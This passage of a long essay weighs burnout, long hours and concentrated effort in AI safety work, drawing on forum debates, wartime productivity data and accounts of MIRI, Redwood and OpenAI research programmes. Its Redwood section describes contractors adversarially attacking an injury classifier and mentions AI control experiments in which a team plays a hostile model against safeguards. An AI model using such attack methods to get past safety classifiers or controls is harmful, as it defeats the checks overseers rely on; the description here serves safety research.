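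Some kinds of trying also don't improve the map. A commenter called TekhneMakre compared the problem to a software project whose programmers have the wrong theory of what the program should do. However hard they work, they only know how to add special cases, such as a rule that 5 + 8 = 13 in a program that should be able to add. TekhneMakre thought that people who face an emergency and don't know what to do may have to get better at philosophy, because it can show them new ways to have an influence. If alignment is like the software project, another thousand hours of experiments might not change p or s. The comparison doesn't show that it is, and even the programmers might need to see a few special cases fail before they can correct their theory.

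### What people stop noticing

Salamon linked her essay to an earlier post, *Slack gives you space to notice/reflect on subtle things*, by Raymond Arnold, who writes as Raemon. Arnold works at Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong. The post begins with the usual reasons for leaving some time free. People with slack don't use up all their resources, can cope with several surprises at once, feel better and find it easier to live up to their principles.

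One winter his team took on many difficult projects together, and he went through these reasons with the alignment researcher John Wentworth. Wentworth said they weren't what interested him most. He saw the point of slack as having space to notice and think about subtle things.

Raemon then divided what people do into three kinds of activity: deliberate work on jobs and projects, rest or random fun, and noticing things that have no immediate bearing on the other two. People mull over what they notice and sometimes find a promising new line of thought. He argued that when people have too much to do, they give up the noticing first. Urgent work is hard to ignore, and people who don't rest eventually have to stop for a week. But people who stop noticing things don't know what they have missed, so nothing similar forces them to start again.

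He thought this mattered most for problems that people don't know how to solve, such as AI alignment. Someone working on such a problem needs part of her mind to be exploring, even if only in the shower. In the illustration, s depends on somebody recognising the right path, which a field full of busy people may be slow to do. The engineer could keep up her hours, meet every deadline and feel fine while this was happening. Elias Schmied's *A simple argument for trying less hard* later applied a similar idea to work that might do harm.

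Arnold called this a rough model, and it is hard to check, because people can't report what they failed to notice. It also leaves out an advantage of intensity, since a person who spends all her waking hours on one problem may notice things about it that a part-time worker would miss. But she is less likely to notice that she should be working on something else, which is the more serious loss when it is unclear what would make AI safe.

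In the comments under Salamon's essay, Arnold suggested a partial remedy, quoting a passage by Ben Hoffman about the Jewish Sabbath. The Sabbath's strict rules make it hard to keep for anyone without enough slack to prepare a day ahead or go a day without work. Jewish law allows people to break the Sabbath to save lives, but Hoffman argued that a person who breaks it every week should consider whether she is living in a permanent emergency. A fixed day off would give the engineer the warning signal that is otherwise missing. Another commenter, who keeps the Sabbath, said that it was often his most productive day of the week, although he couldn't go online or write anything down.

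### Whether hobbies help

Salamon's case for a more normal life depends on what people do with their free time. She thought that many people, by default, read varied books, take up crafts, improve their homes and make friends, and so become more capable in general. Ben Pace, a colleague of Arnold's, wrote that much of daily life instead makes people happy for the moment or raises their standing among friends, as when they host events, send texts or watch YouTube. He proposed sorting daily life into one big bucket for monkeying around and two much smaller ones, for building general resources and for building narrow resources.

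Pace's objection can change the answer in the illustration. When s is 0.8, an hour spent entirely on building capacity is worth 0.24. If less than 42 per cent of the engineer's free time builds any capacity, an average free hour is worth less than the 0.1 she would get from the project, though some of the remaining time may still keep her healthy enough to work. The objection weakens the general advice to live normally more than it weakens Salamon's list, because practice at making films or buildings with other people is plainly different from watching videos.

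A commenter called steven0461 asked how an hour spent on Egyptology, motorcycle repair or fan fiction does more for AI safety than another hour spent thinking about AI risk. He thought people lacked the breadth Salamon had hoped for in 2008 because they judged that its drawbacks outweighed its benefits. If she disagreed, he wanted her to explain how the benefits come about.

She came closest to answering in a reply to Bensinger. She wrote that weighing one thing against another works well when the map is good enough, but that leisure gets its power from something that comes before explicit reasoning, and that hobbies sometimes give people glimpses of new parts of the universe. She added that people could learn by observation which actions and attitudes increase their abilities over the long run. This doesn't answer the question, because her own conclusion, that most people who are burning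 out would do at least as well to build general capacities, also weighs one thing against another on a poor map.

Two better answers give reasons not to let hobbies disappear, though neither shows that everyone should have more of them. Knowledge of Egypt is unlikely to be much use for AI safety, and if its c is 0.05, an hour spent studying it is worth less than an hour on the project, however much time is left. But an absorbing hobby may keep the engineer able to notice things, whatever its subject, and a few hours a week might be enough for that. Variety may also be worth more to the community than to any one member. When nobody knows what knowledge will matter, the first person who understands how governments run large building projects may add more than the five-hundredth who can train a neural network.

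It is unclear how often people lose the ability to have serious hobbies or interests because of effective altruism or AI safety. When Howie Lempel asked Salamon how many people she knew who had, she could easily think of five who had told her something like this without prompting, and about twenty more about whom she was partly guessing. She thought two of the five, and perhaps a quarter of the twenty, had a better chance than most of reducing AI risk.

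Another commenter, Laura B, pointed out that this crowd was prone to depression, and asked whether the same people would have neglected themselves in any other line of work. Salamon said that several people had told her they got worse at hobbies and at relaxing with friends after they began to worry about AI, and that the same had been true of her for many years. The order of events suggests that the worry may have contributed, but she had no comparison with similar people who worked on something else, and she agreed that it would be good to look into the causes in detail.

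Even people who accept Salamon's advice may find it hard to follow. James Lucassen described how working late made him feel virtuous in the evening, although it obviously made the next day worse. Salamon recognised something like this in herself. She had based much of what she did on a story about how her actions mattered, which made it harder to enjoy leisure or friendship for their own sake. Someone who takes up painting because it might help with AI safety is still acting on that story. Salamon said some other trick was needed to get out of it, but didn't say in that exchange what it was.

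### One life before and after powerful AI

Bensinger loved Salamon's essay and did not object to its concrete advice. He complained about a wider class of writing that treats daily life and AI risk as separate. He wrote that half of the blog posts he read seemed cut off from ordinary life, and the other half from the part of his life that would come during and after the invention of powerful AI. He thought Salamon's essay was much better than most, but still felt it was trying to push people in one direction.

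Bensinger thought the goals on either side are often the same. Parents who save for their children's college also want them to live long enough to attend, so reducing AI risk is one way to pursue ordinary hopes. He was suspicious of writing that associates words such as "healthy" and "grounded" with not worrying about extinction but never argues for the connection. He added that many people probably need to hear nearly the opposite of Salamon's advice, because they ask too little of themselves and are less fragile than they think.

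One commenter doubted that work on AI risk is a good way to pursue personal goals. The commenter argued that an expensive American college might cost $200,000 more than a state one over four years and be perhaps 10 per cent better for the child. Many people would be delighted to cut the risk from AI by 10 per cent at that price, which suggests that a family's money helps the child far more when spent on college. Bensinger answered that he still had an interest in AI not killing him and his children. Both were right, because everyone has a large stake in the outcome but one person can usually change it only slightly. Self-interest alone therefore rarely justifies giving up much to reduce the risk.

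Salamon agreed that there is only one world, but worried that people don't always believe what they say about it. Many think they ought to believe that safety work helps, partly because others have an interest in their believing it, but don't really expect it to. In the illustration, such people would state a higher p than they believe. Salamon was especially nervous when they said they would look for love or have children after powerful AI arrives, because some part of them might take this as giving up those goals.

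She spoke partly from experience. In about 2016 she wanted to try for a child, but decided against it because she thought time was short and she could contribute to AI safety. She examined her feelings at length and consulted people around her, and both then and a few years later, she and they thought the decision had worked. After a while, she wrote, she fell into "a sort of bleached out depression" and found it hard to care about anything, which she put down partly to that choice. Bensinger said that her account moved him towards her view. It is one person's interpretation of her own past, and she had called her advice about such goals probably the hardest of her opinions to justify. But if she is right about what happened, a careful person can lose much of her motivation without noticing, and neither she nor her friends will know to take the loss into account.

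### How claims of emergency spread

Salamon cut a section from the essay because she thought its evidence was weaker, and posted it as a comment instead. She had noticed how many people, on Twitter and among her Lyft drivers, talked about some emergency, usually one unrelated to AI. She suspected that such messages spread partly because people who believe something is an emergency have more reason to give up an evening and annoy a few friends by passing the news on. Claims of emergency can therefore become common whether or not they are true.

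Hurry makes this worse, since people who feel rushed tend to judge badly and may spread an argument they would have rejected after a night's sleep. Salamon recommended treating a message of the form "this is an emergency, and you must do that" a little like a request for money. Such a message claims both that there is an emergency and that a particular sacrifice will help, so it is less likely to be true than the first claim alone. She advised special caution when the sacrifice would strengthen the message or the people behind it. She said none of this shows that a particular alarm is false, and that people have to check the evidence about the supposed emergency to find out.

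Employers can misuse a real emergency too. Pace thought that people mostly burned out because of bad working conditions, such as heavy pressure with little power or support, or because they had counted on a community that turned out not to be there. Salamon replied that she had sometimes heard people defend leaving such conditions in place by saying that AI risk was an emergency and managers had no time to fix them. Her argument about one person's time doesn't cover this case, as she acknowledged, because the people who decide are not the ones who burn out.

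Pace later reviewed the essay and wrote that it had shown him why emergencies attracted him. In a fire he has no choice about what to do, so he feels no awkwardness or doubt and doesn't have to take responsibility for anything else. He came to think real emergencies were much rarer than the people around him suggested.

Salamon guessed from the comments that some readers had upvoted her essay to take a stand against burnout. She wrote that she didn't want a rallying cry, because people who have one stop sharing the unfiltered reasoning that could change their minds. She asked readers how to have an honest discussion, one mechanism at a time, about something so close to a sacred value. Buck Shlegeris had already told her, with many hedges, that a high level of burnout might be worth accepting, and she thanked him for saying so when he might have expected disapproval.

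## July 2022: the case for accepting burnout, and what long hours yield

Buck Shlegeris co-founded Redwood Research, a non-profit that runs machine-learning experiments on AI safety. In his comment on *What should you change in response to an “emergency”?*, he asked Salamon how much burnout she thought was best, and suggested it might be a lot. He thought a reasonable number of people would be good enough for an alignment organisation to hire if they could work obsessively for 60 hours a week, but not if they worked 35. Such people could try working 60 hours, and those who couldn't keep it up would burn out and leave alignment work for good. Shlegeris thought the attempt might still maximise expected value, especially if an hour of work loses value quickly because many more people will want to do it later. He called himself "very unconfident" about this.

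The hiring bar makes the gamble more attractive than the extra hours alone. Someone who falls below the bar at 35 hours loses the whole job, not just 25 hours a week of it. If she has little else to offer the field, the field loses little when she tries and fails, so the argument hardly depends on the discount. The argument also leaves out the harm burnout does to her.

### Salamon's answer

Salamon described a world in which she would agree. In it, only one engineering project, such as Redwood's experiments, could affect AI safety, and a new recruit would matter to it for only a year or two, because by then either AI or many newcomers would have arrived. In that world, people who worked obsessively for 60 hours a week would probably produce more than they would at 35. Later in the comment, among views she found harder to justify, she extended the period to perhaps five years. Even then,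 she thought people would need holidays or sabbaths, or many of them would end up working hard at "dumb subtasks".

She didn't think the field was in that situation. She expected AI to take more than two years and probably more than five. The number of people working on safety was growing, but not extremely fast. Most of the engineers were young or new to the field, so they could hope to be more productive in two years, which might roughly cancel the effect of the newcomers. Redwood would also want veterans who knew its methods.

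She had once made a similar forecast about herself. In 2009 she decided that she needed to work hard for only five years, or perhaps ten, because after that she would be a negligible part of the effort, and she concluded that it was all right to cut corners. Thirteen years later, though the field had grown a great deal, she still thought her part was not negligible. This is one person's judgement of her own importance, but it bears directly on Shlegeris's reason for discounting.

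Salamon also doubted that the hiring bar mattered as much as he suggested. Safety projects were short of managers as well as staff. A person just above the bar adds only the difference between her output and the next applicant's or, if the post would otherwise stay empty, her output minus the management it takes up. If the engineer would produce 1.7 units of work a year on the project and the next applicant 1.5, hiring her adds 0.2. If she would produce 0.3 a year on her own at 35 hours a week, that steadier course is better even if the project would never burn her out. This comparison slightly understates the value of joining the project, because the applicant she displaces can do something useful elsewhere.

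She also wrote that the field was still confused and needed people who notice small mismatches between what they are doing and what makes sense, and who will backtrack even if they lose face. She expected more of this from people who average 35 hours a week than from people who average 60, though she made an exception for short sprints and tests of one's limits. She thought that people who work 60-hour weeks for long periods often give up on important personal goals without realising it, and then find it hard to care sincerely about anything.

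In a later reply under *A simple argument for trying less hard*, Elias Schmied guessed that the most influential people are often among those who work hardest. He worried that if hard work distorts judgement, those whose judgement is most distorted may have the most say. Another commenter pointed out that reflecting on one's course can also be a way of trying hard, and that the danger lies in rushing in a direction fixed in advance. On that view, a 60-hour week that includes ten hours of questioning one's direction might be safer than a 35-hour week with none.

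Salamon conceded that it is useful to be able to work on other people's projects and on dull tasks, and that many people can't. She also thought it might be sensible to try 60-hour weeks for a while, especially for someone who found the difficulty appealing. Another commenter thought it unwise to take a 60-hour job just to see whether one burns out, and suggested trying many jobs on many teams to find one where a person can happily work those hours.

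Some people want to work to their limits, whether or not the calculations favor it. A commenter who had read Jonathan Smucker's book on activist movements compared them to working dogs, which find their own job if nobody gives them one, sometimes one their owners dislike. On this view, just telling the field's keenest members to rest may not work. But the commenter had no evidence that giving such people long hours would make them less likely to do harm.

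Salamon's last objection was to thinking of people as labour. She thought firefighters outside a burning building could compare how useful different people were and stay sane, because they can see what each action will do. In a field that doesn't know what works, she expected such talk to make people frightened, preoccupied with status and less willing to say what they think. A friend of hers had complained that guests at a gathering of leading effective altruists kept asking one another which of 30 organisations they worked for. The guests agreed that each organisation had at most a 0.1 per cent chance of saving the world, but paid almost no attention to the far likelier case that none of them would. Salamon's objection concerns the effects of reasoning like Shlegeris's and doesn't show that he was wrong.

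Shlegeris thanked her and wrote that he agreed with "a bunch of this". He said he might later explain more precisely where they differed, so it is unclear which of her points persuaded him.

### When the gamble pays

A short calculation shows how steep the discount has to be. Suppose the engineer produces *a* units of work a year if she works intensely, and each year has a hazard *h* of burning out for good. If she works steadily, she produces 1 unit a year at first, and her output grows at rate *g* as she learns. On either plan, the value of her work falls at the labour discount rate *r*. Added up over all future years, the two plans are worth

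intense: a / (r + h)

steady: 1 / (r − g)

Burnout acts like an extra discount, because a later year counts only if she is still working. Intense work is better when

a > (r + h) / (r − g)

provided that r is greater than g. If it isn't, her skill grows at least as fast as her work loses value, and the steady plan wins.

If output rises in proportion to hours, a is 60/35, or 1.71. If h is 0.3, which gives her about a one in four chance of burning out in the first year, and g is 0.1, then r has to exceed about 0.66. At that rate an hour of work loses almost half its value every year, and the mean horizon, 1/r, is about a year and a half, which is within the "year or two" for which Salamon said she would agree.

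These inputs are invented, and the answer depends heavily on them. The table gives the value of r above which intense work is better.

| | g = 0 | g = 0.05 | g = 0.1 | g = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h = 0.1 | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.38 | 0.62 |
| h = 0.3 | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.90 |
| h = 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.94 | 1.18 |

A robust person who has stopped improving should work long hours whenever the rate is above 0.14, which means a mean horizon shorter than seven years. A fragile beginner should almost never do so. Raising growth by 0.1 raises the threshold by 0.24, while raising the burnout hazard by 0.1 raises it by only 0.14, so how much a person still has to learn matters more here than how easily she burns out.

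For comparison, a timeline with even odds of AGI within eight years adds about 0.09 a year to r. Stephen McAleese's estimates imply that the field grew by about 40 per cent a year from 2022 to 2025. If the value of an hour fell in inverse proportion to the size of the workforce, it would drop by about 29 per cent a year. That is a continuous discount rate of about 0.34, which brings r to a little over 0.4. Even with this assumption, which favours Shlegeris, r is well below 0.66, though it is high enough for most of the milder cases in the table. AI systems that do research may be a reason to use a higher rate.

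The formula understates the case for intense work because it assumes that only the steady worker learns. If both workers improve at 10 per cent a year, the threshold falls from 0.66 to 0.52. A known deadline also favours intense work. If the engineer knew that her work would keep its full value until a certain date and then become worthless, intense work would be better if that date was less than about 2.8 years away. With a hazard of 0.1, the limit would be 5.4 years, close to the five that Salamon was prepared to consider.

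The formula also treats burnout as a constant hazard, but Shlegeris described a trial. Suppose half of all people can keep up 60 hours indefinitely and the other half find out after a year that they can't. Let r be 0.2 and g be 0.1 on either plan. Steady work is then worth 10 units. The trial is worth 9.4 if everyone who fails it leaves the field for good, and 13.9 if they can drop back to 35 hours undamaged. So the trial can make sense at a fairly low discount rate, as long as people stop in time. Salamon didn't notice her own depression for a while, which is a reason to doubt that they will.

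### What the extra hours produce

All these figures assume that 60 hours of work produce 60/35 times as much as 35. The best-known test of that assumption comes from munitions factories. In 1915 the British government set up a committee on the health of munitions workers, many of whom worked 70 hours a week or more. Its investigators copied hours and output from factory wage records without the workers' knowledge. In *The Productivity of Working Hours* (2014), the economist John Pencavel analysed their data with modern statistics.

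His main data come from a large factory in the Midlands, mostly in 1916. They cover four groups: about 100 women who turned fuze bodies on lathes, 40 women who milled screw threads, 56 men and 15 youths. There are 122 weekly observations, with average hours between 24 and 72.5. Most of the workers earned piece rates, so the factory had a reason to count their output accurately. Hours varied with military demand, illness, holidays and shortages of material.

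Pencavel fitted one curve to weeks below 49 hours and another to longer weeks. Output rose in proportion to hours in the shorter weeks, but in the longer ones a 1 per cent increase in hours went with only about a 0.17 per cent increase in output. Output peaked at about 63 hours, and workers produced little more in 70 hours than in 56.

Part of the problem with long weeks was the lack of a day off. For the same weekly hours, output was about 10 per cent lower when people worked on Sunday. Pencavel estimated that a six-day week of 48 hours produced slightly more than a seven-day week of 70. When he accounted for Sunday work separately, his estimate of the weekly hours at which output peaked rose from 63 to 68.

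He also studied 43 individual women who worked between 25 and 63 hours a week at some of the heaviest jobs in shell-making. Their output rose roughly in a straight line with hours, and he found no clear threshold. Most of them worked fewer than 49 hours, so this doesn't contradict the first result, but he concluded that how output changes with hours depends on the worker and the job.

A second paper, *Recovery from work and the productivity of working hours* (Pencavel, 2016), compared each week's output with the hours and days people had worked in adjacent weeks. Pencavel's hypothesis was that a long week leaves too little time to recover before the next one starts. If that is right, figures for single weeks overstate how productive people are when they work long hours week after week.

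By contrast, Collewet and Sauermann (2017) found no threshold when they followed call-centre staff over 33,123 agent-days, according to soon.works' *Does an extra hour of work produce an extra hour of output?*. When the same person worked 1 per cent more hours in a day, she handled about 0.9 per cent more calls. Neither these researchers nor the wartime investigators assigned hours at random, so the results could partly reflect other differences between long and short working days or weeks.

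The evidence lowers the value of *a* somewhat. Pencavel's curve implies that 60 hours produce about 1.6 times as much as 35. His separate estimate for long weeks, which averages over weeks beyond the peak, puts the ratio at about 1.45. With *h* at 0.3 and *g* at 0.1, these ratios raise the threshold for *r* to between 0.78 and 0.99, which corresponds to a mean horizon of 12 to 15 months. The call-centre estimate gives a ratio of 1.62 and a threshold of 0.74, but it is based on daily hours, and nobody knows whether it holds for a 60-hour week.

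The choice of 35 hours as the alternative also matters. Pencavel's workers produced as much per hour in a 48-hour week as in a 35-hour one. On his curve, going from 48 hours to 60 adds only 16 per cent to output. If those last twelve hours account for the whole hazard of 0.3, they are worth working only if r exceeds 2.6, which means a mean horizon of less than five months. Someone deciding whether to work 60 hours should therefore compare it with 48 hours as well as with 35.

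### From fuze bodies to research

Some of this probably applies to research, since researchers also get tired and may need a day off. Studies that Pencavel cites suggest that fatigue affects careful work as well as heavy work. Hospital nurses were more likely to make errors when they worked shifts of more than 12 hours or weeks of more than 40 hours. In Salamon's account, the errors that matter most in alignment are subtle ones, which a tired person could easily miss.

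The 49-hour threshold shouldn't be applied to research. It comes from data on a few factory jobs, and one of Pencavel's samples doesn't show it. A researcher might do her best thinking in the first four hours of the day and gain little from the next four. Or she might need long stretches to get a hard problem into her head, in which case the later hours could be the most productive.

The output also differs, because a finished fuze body has a known use, while research can turn out to be worthless and a wrong conclusion can set other people back months. In the discussion of Salamon's essay, one commenter argued that insight has little to do with hours worked and gave the mathematician June Huh as an extreme example. The commenter admitted that this matters only if insight is what alignment lacks. Someone who has to run 200 experiments or fix a large program is closer to Pencavel's workers,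 and may finish sooner by working longer hours. This fits Salamon's exception for a decisive engineering project.

Employers may not find out for themselves that they can shorten hours without losing output. The economist John Hicks thought the idea had probably never occurred to most of them, though the committee knew of no employer who had adopted shorter hours and wanted to go back. Employers who made shells could count their output, but a research director has no such count and may mistake long hours for progress.

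The munitions figures are also almost no use for estimating h. They can measure how much less people produce when tired, but not how many leave for good, because they cover only people who were at work. Pencavel warns that they may understate fatigue because they leave out those who were at home ill. For much of the war, workers also couldn't move to another munitions firm without a certificate from their employer.

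### How many people burn out, and why

Nobody has a reliable figure for h in AI safety. The most recent survey, in the August 2026 post *What happens after we bring people into AI safety*, has results for only about 80 people working on existential risk, AI safety, animal welfare and other causes. Of these, 68 per cent reported difficulty switching off from work, 59 per cent reported burnout, and 45 per cent had considered cutting back or leaving. The respondents chose to take part, and the post gives no response rate or separate figures for AI safety.

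These percentages can't go into the formula, because Shlegeris was talking about people who leave alignment permanently, and most people who answer a survey about their work are presumably still doing it. According to the August 2026 post, clinical disorders were less common than lasting strain, in which people struggled to rest, stay motivated and keep work within limits. The survey could overstate burnout if people under strain were especially keen to take part, or understate it if those who had already left never saw the survey.

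Larger surveys of effective altruists don't fill the gap. *2021 EA Mental Health Survey Results* analysed 352 responses and found that depression and anxiety were the most common problems. But its organisers wanted to learn about the experiences of people who struggle with their mental health, not to measure how many do. In *How Are EAs Really Doing?*, Reason, Inga and Torres Latorre (February 2026) invited effective altruists to fill in a survey on mental health and productivity and promised to publish the results. Because the invitation was open, the respondents will again be self-selected. A better study would list everyone who joined the field in a given year and find out a few years later who had left and why.

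It would also have to separate the effect of hours from that of other features of a job. In the 2022 discussion, Ben Pace blamed most burnout on bad working conditions and empty promises of support. Salamon suspected that some newcomers half-deliberately avoid checking such promises because hope makes them work harder. She suspected that others who want the work done also avoid checking on the newcomers' behalf, for the same reason. She wanted people to put more effort into building a real community and less into making newcomers expect one.

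The 2026 post offers some support for Pace. Its author spent a summer at Constellation, an office shared by people from many AI safety organisations, and saw one well-connected newcomer burn out quickly and return to a more conventional path. Workload alone didn't seem to explain it. The newcomer already had trouble separating work from the rest of life, and colleagues and housemates all talked about AI. A senior programme manager suggested that people in the field can burn out without working the longest hours, because the moral stakes make it hard to stop. Several other newcomers got unclear expectations and poor follow-through from senior people who were very good in a crisis. These are one observer's impressions of an intense place, and the post says the problem may be smaller than it looks from there.

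Suppose Pace is right, and a bad job carries a hazard of 0.3 whether the engineer works 35 hours or 60. Then, with g at 0.1, intense work is better at any discount rate, because she will be gone in a few years either way. Shorter hours would do little for her or the field, but better management could help a lot. At a discount rate of 0.2, cutting the hazard from 0.3 to 0.1 raises the expected value of her work by two thirds, nearly as much as going from 35 hours to 60 would if every hour were equally productive.

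## 2017 to 2025: what came of five concentrated research programmes

Salamon's case for general capacity depends on her claim that people have poor maps of how to make AI safe. Several groups trusted their maps enough to hire people to follow them, so their results are a test of her claim. If most of these programmes failed, then p, the chance that a given path is right, is probably low. If people learned from the failures where to look next, then s, the chance of recognising the right path in time, is higher.

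All five programmes below were research bets, but it is less clear how far they were concentrated effort, because there is little public record of how long their staff worked or how many burned out. They are therefore better evidence about how well people can judge which research directions are promising than about the harm exhaustion does.

### MIRI's search for new foundations

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had changed direction several times before 2017. Yudkowsky and two others founded it in 2000 to build smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, on the assumption that greater intelligence brings greater morality. He decided that this assumption was wrong, and by about 2003 MIRI had turned to alignment. From 2006 to 2012 it mostly built communities of people interested in existential risk and in better reasoning. In 2013 it moved to agent foundations, the mathematical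 study of systems that have to reason about a world they are part of.

MIRI (2017) announced in its fundraising post that it would explore new research directions alongside agent foundations. Most modern AI systems learn by gradient descent, in which a program makes many small adjustments to a network to reduce its errors. The resulting network can be very capable, but nobody designed its inner workings or fully understands them. In *2018 Update*, MIRI's executive director, Nate Soares (2018), wrote that MIRI wanted a different low-level method that was as widely applicable as gradient descent but transparent from the start. It didn't have to be as fast or convenient as existing methods. Staff wrote much of the software in Haskell, a programming language popular with people who like mathematical abstraction.

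The bet rested on several assumptions. MIRI's researchers thought that a powerful system built on principles like today's would be too opaque to align, even if other people made it much more robust. They thought the main obstacle was confusion. Soares compared people's ideas about alignment to his own ideas about infinity when he was ten, which no amount of rearranging would have made coherent. He expected that people would have to clear up some confusions before they could attempt others (Ord's serial depth), and that a small group could do it. He also believed that good engineers could now make progress on MIRI's research, which had previously needed a rare type of mathematician.

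Soares wrote that "haste is essential". He also told applicants that MIRI valued weekends, holidays and avoiding burnout, so a group can work urgently without asking its staff to exhaust themselves.

MIRI decided to keep most of its results secret unless it had a specific reason to release them. Its researchers worried that an insight about alignment might also help people build more powerful AI, and they said they thought more freely knowing they wouldn't have to publish. Soares accepted that this would make it harder to recruit, get useful criticism from outsiders and show donors what they were paying for.

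Salamon was on MIRI's board at the time. Soares quoted her as saying that MIRI seemed to be taking "a straight shot at what looks like the critical thing". By the time she wrote about poor maps in 2022, she had watched up close as an approach she found promising failed, which may help to explain her doubts.

The programme grew quickly. MIRI (2019) reported that it had hired eight researchers in two years and that a ninth would bring the research team to 20, though not all of them worked on the new directions. The whole organisation spent about $6 million that year. Progress had been slower than expected, but Soares felt a little less confused every week and expected results he would find more exciting before long.

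A year later, Soares wrote in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* that the project had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. He didn't know whether the cause was their execution, the difficulty of the subject or a flaw in the underlying theory. He and some of his colleagues still had some hope for the theory.

The researchers felt each week that they were gaining clarity, but this turned out to be a poor guide to whether the work would succeed, and because the work was secret, few outsiders could have told them so. Soares also treated the near deadline as a reason to stop, whereas people usually cite one as a reason to push harder on their existing project. He thought the work was going too slowly to matter before AGI arrived, so the time was better spent looking for something else.

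The decision also came during the pandemic, when many of the researchers lived and worked together in quiet rural places. They reported shorter feedback cycles, more experiments on the questions most likely to change their minds, and more changes of course, the largest of which was dropping the 2017 directions. This fits Raemon's account of slack as room to notice things, but it is weak evidence for that account because the researchers had also seen another year of disappointing results by then.

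### What MIRI did next

Some staff left because MIRI was moving away from the work that particularly suited them. Others tried to rescue the 2017 research or switched to different experiments. At least two former MIRI staff later worked at Redwood Research. Buck Shlegeris had helped recruit MIRI's engineers, and Seraphina Nix, whom MIRI hired as a researcher in February 2020, was second author on Redwood's paper on adversarial training.

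MIRI's financial reserves were a form of general capacity that let it spend time without a plan. MIRI (2024) explained that it didn't have to raise funds while it reconsidered its strategy because it had received large donations in 2020 and 2021 and its research programme was smaller. Its yearly spending fell from $7.7 million in 2020 to $5.4 million in 2022.

In 2023 MIRI chose to focus on policy and communication. Its chief executive, Malo Bourgon, explained why in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (2024). GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were more impressive than some of his colleagues had expected, which made AGI seem closer. They had also become less hopeful that anyone would find a technical solution in time. Politicians and the public had responded better to warnings about extinction than MIRI had predicted. MIRI's new aim was an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human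 AI.

Not everyone at MIRI agreed. A footnote in the update contains the objection that in the medium to long term MIRI is better at research than at public persuasion, and that regulators need technical work on safety standards. On the forum where Bourgon posted the update, one reader wondered whether people hired for technical ability and optimism about alignment could do such different work. Another expected MIRI to gain little political influence and to discourage others from technical research.

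By the end of 2025, MIRI had about seven people in communications and a separate governance team, and was doing only a small amount of alignment research (MIRI, 2025). Soares and Yudkowsky had published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which reached number seven on the *New York Times* non-fiction list. MIRI thought it was too early to judge the book's effect. Donors funded the new direction. A winter fundraiser brought in $3.4 million, just over half its target, and two later gifts added $12.9 million, according to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026).

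MIRI remained a healthy organisation after its research programme failed, but other researchers learned little from the failure. They knew that a capable group had spent nearly four years on the idea without success, but they couldn't tell which step had gone wrong because MIRI had not published the technical details.

### Redwood's injury filter

Redwood's project was narrower and easier to judge. In 2021 its researchers set out to make a language model that continued fan fiction without ever describing an injury. They wanted practice at removing one kind of failure completely, because a single mistake by a powerful AI system might be catastrophic.

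Their method was adversarial training, in which people look for inputs that a system handles badly and then train the system on them. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, described how it worked:

1. A language model read three sentences of a story and proposed a fourth.
2. A second model, the classifier, estimated the probability that the new sentence injured someone. If the score was above a very low threshold, the system threw the sentence away and tried again.
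3. Contractors attacked the classifier by writing injuries that it scored as safe.
4. The researchers added these examples to the training data, trained a new classifier and repeated the attack.

Contractors wrote the first 1,492 training examples by hand, and GPT-3 paraphrased examples of this kind to produce another 12,514. Contractors produced the last 4,904 using a tool that highlighted the words that most affected the classifier's score and suggested replacements that would lower it.

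The twelve authors measured how long a contractor needed to find a failure.

| | Before adversarial training | After adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| With the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |

The training roughly doubled the time an attacker needed to find a failure, a real but small improvement for a project that wanted no failures at all. At Redwood's estimate of about $8 for 13 minutes of a contractor's time, the cost of finding a failure rose to about $16. The time would have to double about twelve more times before an attacker needed a full working year to find one.

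Adversarial training didn't help with ordinary stories either. On a test set with 2,447 injuries that nobody had written to fool the classifier, the original and final versions each missed two. Both did well because the threshold was so low that they also rejected about a quarter of harmless sentences, although this hardly affected the quality of the stories.

In September 2022, the team published a much less favourable account. The researchers admitted that they had fallen well short of their original aim, a system that, as far as anyone could tell, never produced an injury. One of them had needed only about 40 minutes with the tool to write a completion in which a character's eyes exploded and he died instantly. The classifier gave it a 0.10 per cent chance of containing an injury. The team regretted the overly positive tone of its first announcement and added a note to say so.

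The researchers also explained what they thought had gone wrong. They had told contractors to push the classifier's score as low as possible, which rewarded borderline injuries, so the classifier saw few blatant ones in training. They had retrained it only once during the last round of attacks, so contractors could keep using the same few tricks. They also came to think they had chosen the wrong task, because a classifier can miss an injury when it doesn't understand the sentence, whereas the disasters they feared would come from a system that understands what it is doing.

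Redwood's researchers thought better choices might have produced better results, so they didn't conclude that adversarial training was a bad idea. But they moved to simpler tasks that a program could check automatically, because they expected to learn faster that way. Redwood had about 15 researchers at its peak, but it later changed direction more than once and lost about ten people. From 2023 it became known for AI control, the study of how to use AI systems safely even if they are trying to do harm. In a typical control experiment, one team plays the part of a hostile model and tries to beat safeguards designed by another team. This continues the injury filter project's practice of paying people to attack a safety method.

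In her reply to Shlegeris, Salamon had used Redwood's experiments as an example of work that might sometimes justify 60-hour weeks. An engineer who wore herself out on the injury filter in early 2022 would have helped produce a result that her own team soon called weaker than it had hoped. If she still had the energy to help find out why, she would have learned something useful for her next project.

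### Ten months of OpenAI's four-year plan

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment, led by its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and by Jan Leike. Its goal was to solve, within four years, the main technical problems of aligning AI much smarter than people. OpenAI promised the team 20 per cent of the computing power the company had secured by the time of the announcement. The team planned to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person and then use many copies of it to do the rest.

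Leike and Sutskever assumed that the usual way of training AI systems, in which people judge what the systems produce, would stop working once the systems did things that people couldn't judge. The team's best-known result was an attempt to study this in advance. Since nobody has an AI system much smarter than people, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues used a small model as the teacher and a large one as the pupil in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). The small model, about as capable as GPT-2, labelled examples and made many mistakes. The researchers trained GPT-4 on those labels and measured how much of its own ability it showed:

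recovered = (pupil's score − teacher's score) / (score with correct labels − teacher's score)

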